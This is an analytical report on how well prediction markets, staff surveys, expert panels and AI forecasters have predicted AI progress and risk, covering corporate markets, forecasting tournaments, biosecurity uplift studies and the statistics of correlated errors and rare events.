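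Experienced traders countered the optimistic bias because they were more likely to bet on bad outcomes. People who had made money tended to do so again, and those who had lost money were more likely to stop trading. By the end of the two and a half years, the optimism had almost disappeared.

More trading in a single contract didn't have the same effect. The bias was close to zero in a contract's first five trades but about 16 points between the 101st and 200th. Contracts that attract 200 trades may differ from the rest, but a busy market inside a company isn't a safeguard against optimism. A long series of questions with quick answers seems to have helped, by letting people learn whether they were good at forecasting.

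### Colleagues who sit together

Cowgill and colleagues also had the locations of employees' desks, and found that people who sat close together made similar bets. An employee trading a contract was 12 to 20% more likely to buy than sell if a colleague ten feet away had already bet on that outcome. The similarity weakened with distance across a floor. People on different floors of the same building bet no more alike than people in different cities.

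Sitting near each other seems to have made Google employees bet alike. Employees in the United States changed desks about every 90 days. Their bets resembled those of their current neighbours and of people who had sat nearby three months earlier, but not those of people who would sit nearby three months later. If Google had just been seating like-minded people together, their bets would probably have resembled those of future neighbours too.

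Professional contacts also made similar bets, while friendship made little difference. Since many of the questions had little to do with people's main jobs, Cowgill and colleagues suggest that employees may have discussed them mainly when it was easy. Colleagues might share information across much greater distances on a subject central to their work.

Talking to neighbours can make each person better informed, so correlated bets aren't necessarily bad forecasts. But they make it easy to overestimate how much evidence a price or a survey contains. If one engineer sees a model fail at a task and mentions it at lunch, five people may lower their estimates because of the same failure. Someone reading the results may think that five people found separate reasons for reassurance.

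Shared incentives and moods cause a different problem, because they can push everyone's errors in the same direction. If a rising share price makes all employees ten points too optimistic, the average of 500 employees is still ten points too high. Adding outsiders would help more than adding colleagues. The 16 people in Anthropic's February survey came from several areas of research, which may have reduced the overlap in what they had seen, but they all worked for the same company. (Correlated errors can be put into a formula, which matters for expert panels too.)

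### Why companies stopped

*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland), a 2021 review written for the lending company Upstart, names 27 organisations that had tried prediction markets. Several early results were encouraging. In *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, Chen and Plott (2002) reported that markets at Hewlett-Packard forecast sales better than the company's usual methods. At Siemens, an internal market correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, although the planning tools suggested the company could meet it. Only about 20 to 60 people traded in these two companies' markets.

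Intel tried a related system based on the pooled betting used at racetracks. According to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*, it was very accurate at short horizons and beat Intel's official forecast 59% of the time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz count 46 sales forecasts in Intel's markets. If the 59% refers to those, the system was more accurate than the official forecast about 27 times and less accurate 19 times, a narrow margin that could easily happen by chance.

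The markets closed despite their good results. Hewlett-Packard's seem to have ended along with its collaboration with academics at Caltech, and Google's ended after their main advocates left. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior management closed or limited a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. Managers may have disliked being judged before a project was finished, or they may already have known about the problems and not wanted to discourage other employees.

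Google launched another internal prediction market, Gleangen, in 2020. Schwarz and Taylor (2021), in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, report over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees, on subjects such as COVID-19, engineering milestones and new technology. They describe forecasts on the first 200 probability questions as "fairly accurate", based on a chart of forecasts made between six months and one week before the questions were resolved. But 200 questions are too few to measure accuracy precisely. Spread evenly over ten bands of probability, they leave 20 in each, and the share of events that happen in a band of 20 can easily differ from the true probability by 20 percentage points.

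Gleangen had far more participants than the earlier markets, but Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *Mantic Monday* saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to it. Its most popular use was predicting when staff would have to return to the office. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), a history of Gleangen by its creator, Dan Schwarz, describes how hard it was to turn employees' predictions into something decision-makers could use.

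The CIA, the wider US intelligence community and British intelligence analysts have also tried internal markets. According to Asterisk, some trials went better than others, but all were small. Intelligence questions are more like questions about AI risk than car sales forecasts are, since many concern rare events and depend on secret evidence. Because such events are rare, a small trial contains too few of them to show whether traders judged the risks correctly.

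Yagudin and colleagues advised Upstart against an internal market, with possible exceptions for limited uses and for questions about the wider economy. They were much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why. One problem is the work of writing questions that are precise enough to settle, that employees know something about, and that could change a decision. Another is that a company lacks a public market's large pool of skilled traders. Even if decisions became 20% better, managers might notice only the cost.

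They also thought that academics had overstated the benefits, partly because researchers who lose interest in a method rarely publish their reasons. This seems fair, although Koch's market had been running for almost five years when the study's data ended. The strongest results also come from comparing markets with methods used at least 15 years ago, and companies now have better forecasting software.

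### Internal markets at AI developers

In December 2025, the newsletter The Deep View reported that Google and Anthropic have internal markets in which employees bet play money. Its issue on *Prediction Markets* credits The Information, a technology news site, and was probably referring to that site's article that month on suspicious Polymarket bets about OpenAI and Google.

The newsletter's one example of what employees bet on is when a given team will finish a project. Google's market is presumably Gleangen. There are no public figures for how many people trade on Anthropic's market or how accurate its prices are.

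The example also resembles the questions on which Google's employees were once 24 percentage points too optimistic. With the same bias, a price of 60% on finishing a security upgrade would mean a real chance of about 36%. Manifold's markets on personal goals suggested a much smaller correction. But Google's bias faded as people gained experience, so the right correction could also be close to zero.

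### What a safety decision would have to ask

The questions that internal markets have answered well share some features that many safety questions lack.

| Question | When the answer arrives | How people know the answer | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many pickup trucks will Ford sell next week? | Within weeks | Sales records | Years of weekly figures |
| Will Google launch a product by the end of the quarter? | Within three months | Anyone can check | Many earlier launches |
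| Will a developer finish a security upgrade by June? | By June | An audit, if the promise was precise | Some |
| Could this model replace a junior researcher within three months? | Perhaps never clearly | Company officials decide | Very few |
| Will releasing this model lead to a catastrophe? | Perhaps years later | It is obvious if it happens | None |

The security upgrade and the score of a developer's next model on a particular test could both work as market questions. Employees know something about both, and the answers come soon enough for people to learn from their mistakes. For this reason, Schwarz and Taylor suggest that companies start with questions about the next quarter instead of the next year.

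It is much harder to write a contract on whether a model could replace a junior researcher, because somebody has to decide whether it could. If company officials decide, employees will bet on what the officials will announce. A market can also pay out according to its own final price, as Ford's car-features markets did after the company changed their rules. Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who left these markets out of their analysis, call them beauty contests because each trader tries to guess what the others will think. If everyone expects the price to end at 20%, betting on 20% pays off whether or not it is a good estimate.

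Google's overoptimistic traders saw their losses at the end of each quarter, and many of them stopped trading. But an employee who badly underestimates a 2% risk of catastrophe will almost always appear to have been right.

Even AI questions with clear answers may be unusually hard to forecast. Schwarz told Clara Collier in an interview for *Behind the scenes* that the best accuracy people achieve on the future of AI is "not that much better than random chance", while forecasts of the economy come much closer to perfection. This is one experienced person's impression, but it suggests that a company shouldn't expect Koch's results on economic figures to carry over to forecasts about its next model.

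### Pressures on staff

At an AI developer, an employee who gives a high estimate of risk might delay a product, reduce the value of their shares or annoy a manager. Some of these pressures are well documented, but nobody has shown that they change employees' forecasts of AI risk.

Many employees have a lot of money at stake. According to an Axios story relayed by Webull, investors offered to buy roughly $6 billion of shares from Anthropic's current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $350 billion, but the employees chose to sell less than that. A funding round in May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion. Such holdings may make people underestimate danger, but this is conjecture. Google's share-price effect is weak evidence for it, since Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the effect to passing moods, not wealth. Shareholders also have good reason to worry about an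 accident that could ruin their company.

Career pressure has more support, though the evidence is indirect. Optimism at Google was strongest for projects that employees controlled, as we would expect if people bet on their own deadlines to impress management. But new employees were the most optimistic, and the bias varied with the share price and faded over time. These patterns fit honest overconfidence better. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think both played a part.

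Confidentiality is the best-documented constraint. Google decided against running markets on the subjects that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Its chief economist, Hal Varian, explained that the company most wanted probabilities for sensitive matters such as acquisitions, but anyone who saw the price would have had inside information. Rules about public markets are also getting stricter. OpenAI now explicitly bans employees from using confidential information to bet in these markets (Semafor, *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). In May 2026, US authorities charged a Google engineer over bets allegedly based on confidential search data (Intelligize, *Easy Prediction for 2026*).

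Secrecy could be especially harmful to a market on dangerous AI abilities. At Google, the people closest to a project tended to be optimistic about it, while longer-serving engineers at headquarters who weren't on the team bet the other way. If a developer limits trading to the dozen people who have seen a test result, it may exclude the colleagues most likely to correct them.

The evidence on whether employees fear speaking up is mixed. For six quarters in a row, Google missed its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project. Employees bet heavily against the hire, and an executive joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management changed its plans and made the hire that quarter. The four companies that closed or limited their markets reacted very differently, and their employees may have concluded that bad news was unwelcome.

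The idea that staff at AI developers are afraid to give high estimates of risk in a survey or market is still conjecture, and so is METR's worry about pressure in Anthropic's follow-up conversations. A developer could test for this fear by asking half of its respondents anonymously and the other half by name, but with only 16 respondents it would detect only a very large difference.

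## How well have small panels predicted AI progress?

Panels of experts and skilled forecasters have mostly expected AI to reach high test scores later than it did, in one important case about five years later. They have sometimes greatly overestimated how much AI would help people do practical work. Their accuracy on short-term questions has been almost no help in deciding whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe to believe.

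### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, included 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says both groups have distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future. The two groups disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

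Nobody can check those numbers yet, but the tournament also included short-term questions. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared those outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
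|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results all depended on the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. If we count them as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI by roughly 3 to 1. Treating them as independent would raise the ratio to about 65 to 1, calculated by dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four ratios.

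Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

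Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate the rules would be if AI ability jumped suddenly.

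The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether the more accurate forecasters had different views of long-term risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. A developer therefore can't assume that the panellists with the best short-term scores will give better estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Some medium-term questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

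### A date of 2030, overtaken in 2025

The institute's 2025 study of biological risk came closest to forecasting a safety threshold, because its participants predicted both when AI would gain a worrying ability and how much danger would follow. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

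In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that large language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. They thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

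The test's questions are about fixing problems in complex laboratory procedures. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the individual virologists on questions matched to their fields. Most of the panel's experts expected no AI system to match the top team before 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that AI had crossed the panel's threshold in early 2025, so the forecast was out of date by the time the study appeared.

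When a test can measure an ability, a forecast is useful mainly for deciding how early to start preparing. The panel's forecast failed at this, because a developer that had planned its safeguards around the predicted date would have been about five years late. Running the test on each new model would have revealed the ability as soon as it appeared.

The estimate of danger is much harder to check, because even a 1.5% risk leaves a better than 98% chance that no such epidemic happens in 2028. But a later survey gives some evidence of how firmly people hold such conditional estimates. In the second half of 2025, after AI had passed the virology test, the institute asked a group of 77 people almost the same question about 2028. Their median was again 0.3%.

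The two results don't strictly conflict. The second panel had a different mix of members, and its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The 1.5% forecast assumed other abilities too, and some panelists may have expected good safeguards. Still, anyone who took the first panel's answer literally would have raised their estimate up to fivefold in 2025, and the second panel's answer doesn't support that increase.

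### Beginners in a laboratory

The second survey was part of a test of whether AI helps people do hands-on lab biology. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in rebuilding a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus LLMs available in summer 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

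Before the results came in, the forecasters predicted how many novices would finish all three tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
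| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the true rate for novices with AI could plausibly be as high as 13%, but not the 27% the panel forecast. The panel's forecast of 12% for novices without AI was within the margin of error, so its clearest mistake was overestimating how much AI would help.

The virologists did worst, even though they knew the most about the laboratory work. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard that work is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, the difference from the other groups wasn't statistically significant, so the result doesn't justify keeping specialists off such panels.

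When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By their own account, the median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. This is smaller than the fivefold rise in the earlier study, although a trial with real people is arguably stronger evidence than a written test.

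The forecasters also lowered their expectations for future trials, predicting a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, because AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Finding out would require repeating the trial.

Virology panels therefore erred in both directions at about the same time. One predicted that AI would match experts on a written test years later than it did, and another greatly overestimated what beginners could do with AI of that generation. A developer that takes expert-level test scores as evidence that AI greatly helps beginners could impose safeguards before they are needed. Acting early may be worthwhile, but the developer should do so deliberately.

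### Predicting a developer's own risk levels

In late 2024 and early 2025, a survey by the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress over the coming year. Its 421 respondents were an unusual group, and too many to count as a small panel. Most had five years or less of experience in AI, half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

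| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

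These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The 2022 tournament had a similar result on catastrophe.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, a question very close to whether a developer will declare that it has crossed a threshold. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to prove much.

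A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. Forecasts about a company's thresholds therefore depend partly on whether the company keeps them.

Epoch AI thinks the respondents went wrong on biology because they underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise. The laboratory trial makes this less certain, since it found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant benefit. OpenAI's rating covered later models and other kinds of help. A company can also raise a rating before the evidence is conclusive, so the respondents may have misjudged OpenAI's caution as much as the technology.

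*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) includes professional forecasters' estimates of when AI would reach high scores on Google DeepMind's own tests of abilities such as persuasion and hacking. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a comparison with later scores, so the exercise shows that a developer can get dated forecasts for its own tests, but not whether those forecasts are accurate.

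### A standing panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

One early question, answered by 277 experts (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025) in August and September 2025, was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance by 2040. If every year was equally likely to bring the breakthrough, that implied about a 7% chance of one by the end of 2026. Success that early would be surprising by the panel's estimate, but it wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because the panel considered success by 2040 more likely than not.

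In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the article that this score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving two would have roughly matched the 2026 forecast, so on a test this small, a few lucky answers can make a forecast look five years too slow.

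The panel's June 2026 update concerned METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028, though eight hours was less than one and a half doublings from the 8 May figure.

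Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. A job involves much more than a test, so the panel's underestimates of progress on tests don't prove that these dates are too late. The laboratory trial shows that AI's performance on tests and at work can differ widely.

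The wording of the questions is also a problem. The panel was asked whether and when most panellists would agree that AGI existed, not when it would exist. An earlier question asked people to predict how their colleagues would later describe AI's progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. Comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised the text after readers objected. If panellists expect 23% of their colleagues to call progress rapid, that doesn't mean they see a 23% chance of rapid progress, so a rule that treated the figure as that chance would be using the wrong forecast.

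The forecasting site Metaculus draws on far more people, but participation there can be thin too. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, its Spring 2026 Cup had 1,130 entrants, and only 54 answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

### Judging one's own work

Anthropic's staff surveys relied on employees' sense of what AI could do for them. METR tested that kind of judgment in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

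Outsiders did no better, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in completion time and machine-learning researchers 38%. The result had a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39% longer, and covered only people working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. But the developers also got the direction wrong after finishing the tasks, and that error is hard to dismiss because they were judging work they had just done rather than predicting.

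METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Developers who returned from the first study seemed to take about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The first study still shows that people's impressions of AI's help are a poor substitute for measurement, but given the follow-up, it can't be used to argue that they always exaggerate that help.

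This matters for the largest survey of a developer's staff so far, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026, the researchers asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. Among the staff, 59% said AI cuts the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about its future progress. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. When Sacher and colleagues put people's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% among staff and 5.4% among the public.

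With samples this large, chance explains almost none of the gap. The staff may know something the public doesn't, since they see the newest models and use them every day. Their forecasts may also reflect their choice to work at a company whose future depends on rapid progress. No one can tell until 2030 which explanation matters more, and until then the choice of panel largely determines the answer.

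### Do the errors run one way?

Results on well-defined tests give some support to the view that panels underestimate the pace of AI progress. Apart from SWE-Bench Verified, nearly every test score discussed here was at or above the median forecast, or was reached years before the expected date. If panels always erred in this direction, moving every forecast date earlier would be a simple remedy.

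An older set of forecasts suggests that forecasters don't underestimate every measure of AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) looked at 111 questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, such as the computing power used and the number of research papers. Overall, their forecasts were only slightly better than chance.

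The laboratory trial and METR's first study fit this division between tests and practice, but revenue doesn't. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

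Prominent forecasters have also changed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individuals who publish dates for AGI. Almost all who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, and everyone who revised them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Anyone who applied a fixed correction to these forecasts in either year would have seemed right for only a few months.

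Most of the forecasts that were too slow were wrong for the same reason, because forecasters underestimated how quickly language models would improve after 2022, so the questions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. A developer could reasonably start preparing safeguards well before a panel's median date for a test score, because being early usually does less harm than being five years late. There is no comparable basis for raising or lowering a panel's estimate of harm.

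### AI systems as extra forecasters

Good human forecasters are scarce. Hiring a team of them can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, while one AI system answered a difficult question in five minutes for $8. At that price, AI forecasts could make some mispricings in thin markets worth correcting. The $570 reward for undoing a one-point push in a heavily subsidised market would pay for about 70 such forecasts, but the 60 cents or less on offer in the Manifold experiment wouldn't pay for one.

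AI forecasting systems have improved quickly. In each season of its FutureEval tournament, Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. For a question that resolves yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability to the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20, meaning it typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened. *FutureEval Spring Results* puts the average at −1.25 in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts it at −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 difference was statistically significant.

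In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a different set of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute acknowledged that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with human forecasters. The Metaculus results don't have these weaknesses, because the professionals there answered the same questions at the same time and could read each other's comments.

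Good Judgment's other objection, that AI forecasts can lean on market prices, matters more for safety decisions. When an earlier AI model, GPT-4.5, could see prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. In a Financial Times test, an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, but its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. If someone pushed a thin market on AI accidents from 9% to 12%, a developer might ask an AI system for a second opinion. If the system looked up the price and answered 12%, it would be repeating the manipulated number, and the developer would have no independent evidence.

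AI systems may also make the same mistakes as one another even when they see no market price. In a survey after the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed respondents outside Metaculus all said they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version in their final forecast, and nine used GPT-5.4. Their search tools and instructions differed, but a systematic error in that family of models could affect all ten. Astral Codex Ten asked two competing systems for the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%, but that agreement is reassuring only if they reached it in different ways.

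Adding more AI systems can make a panel less accurate. In the summer tournament, combining all 274 systems gave a score of −12.08, far worse than combining only the best ten. In spring, teams of two to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse as they added weaker members. A panel of 100 AI forecasters could therefore be less accurate than a panel of four, even though it would look far more authoritative.

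The successes so far also come from questions that resolved within months. There is little evidence on how AI systems handle unusual events years away, which is why Astral Codex Ten distrusted the low estimate for the treaty. A developer would probably be safest running a few systems built on different companies' models, hiding market prices from them, and having a person investigate when the systems' answers differ sharply from the human panel's.

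## Can a dozen experts set a threshold or estimate a rare risk?

A dozen experts can help choose a threshold, because they can give their reasons and a developer can add a margin of safety. But they can't show that the risk of a catastrophe is 1% rather than 5%, however carefully someone combines their answers. Experts who read the same research tend to make the same mistakes, and no panel has a long enough track record to test such small probabilities.

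### How much independent information a panel holds

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as the optimism of Google's employees. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, put this into a formula. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of one forecaster. With unrelated errors it would be 1/*n* times as large, so the panel is worth only

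*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. For 16 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 16/8.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation of errors | 5 people | 16 people | 100 people | Most that any number of people can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 16 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

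Suppose each person's estimate typically misses by 20 percentage points. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.5, the average of 16 estimates typically misses by almost 15 points, compared with five if the errors were independent. The average of a thousand estimates would still miss by 14.

Recruiting forecasters who make different errors helps more than simply recruiting more forecasters. Two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth 1.8 independent ones, almost as much as the 16 colleagues. Suppose a company replaces eight of those colleagues with outsiders, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another but only 0.1 with the errors of the remaining colleagues. The panel still has 16 people, but it is now worth 3.0 independent forecasters instead of 1.9.

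Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of AI risk, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Measuring it would take many questions with known answers. Agreement among experts isn't enough to measure it, because experts who agree closely may all be right or all be wrong.

### What a unanimous answer proves

Suppose a company picks 16 employees at random and none of them thinks a new model could replace a researcher. If a fraction *p* of all staff thought it could, the chance of picking none of them would be (1 − *p*)^16, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the result is consistent with as many as one employee in six thinking so, or about 340 people in a company of 2,000. This bound assumes random sampling, so it doesn't strictly apply when a company picks people from particular teams, as Anthropic did with its 16 respondents.

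The 17% is an upper limit on how common the opinion is, not on the probability that the model can replace a researcher. Even if a survey of every employee found that exactly 3% hold the view, those 3% might be the only people who had tried the model on the right task. Most of a panel can also be wrong, as the biosecurity specialists were about the virology test.

### How long a record a rare risk needs

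The same arithmetic shows how hard it is to check a forecast of a rare event. Suppose a panel forecasts a low risk of a serious accident before each release of a new model, but a critic suspects the real rate is 5% per release. If the critic is right, the chance of *n* releases in a row without an accident is 0.95^*n*, which first drops below 5% at 59 releases. Rejecting the critic's rate at the 5% significance level therefore takes 59 accident-free releases, and rejecting a rate of 1% takes 299.

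| Independent forecasts in a row with no event | Highest rate still compatible with the record | Time needed at four releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 years |
| 59 | 5% | 15 years |
| 299 | 1% | 75 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 749 years |

The table understates the problem. Successive models from one developer share training methods and safeguards, so their releases aren't independent trials. The models also become more capable, so a clean record with weaker ones is poor evidence about stronger ones.

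Engineers in other industries also estimate risks that are too rare to measure by counting disasters. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying, which is too long to check by watching one aircraft. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 showed how to estimate such risks by breaking a nuclear accident down into failures of pumps, valves and operators, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. This approach is called probabilistic risk assessment.

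Estimating a rare risk depends on knowing in advance how a system can fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this condition holds reasonably well for reactors and aircraft but not for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings. Their paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. The EU code of practice nevertheless calls for developers to use state-of-the-art methods, without defining them.

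### Procedures for small panels

When the parts of a risk have no failure records either, the numbers have to come from experts. The oldest formal way to ask them is the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963. Experts answer separately, see one another's answers without names attached, and then answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which explores using language models for such exercises, lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and a second round lets people correct a misunderstanding.

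The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modern variant in which experts first study the question and answer alone. They then discuss their reasons and give a second, private answer, and the organiser combines these answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to expose ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to reach a consensus. For each quantity, they give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Letting them state their own confidence is supposed to reduce the common tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. Hanea and colleagues (2016) found that the second answers were more accurate than the first.

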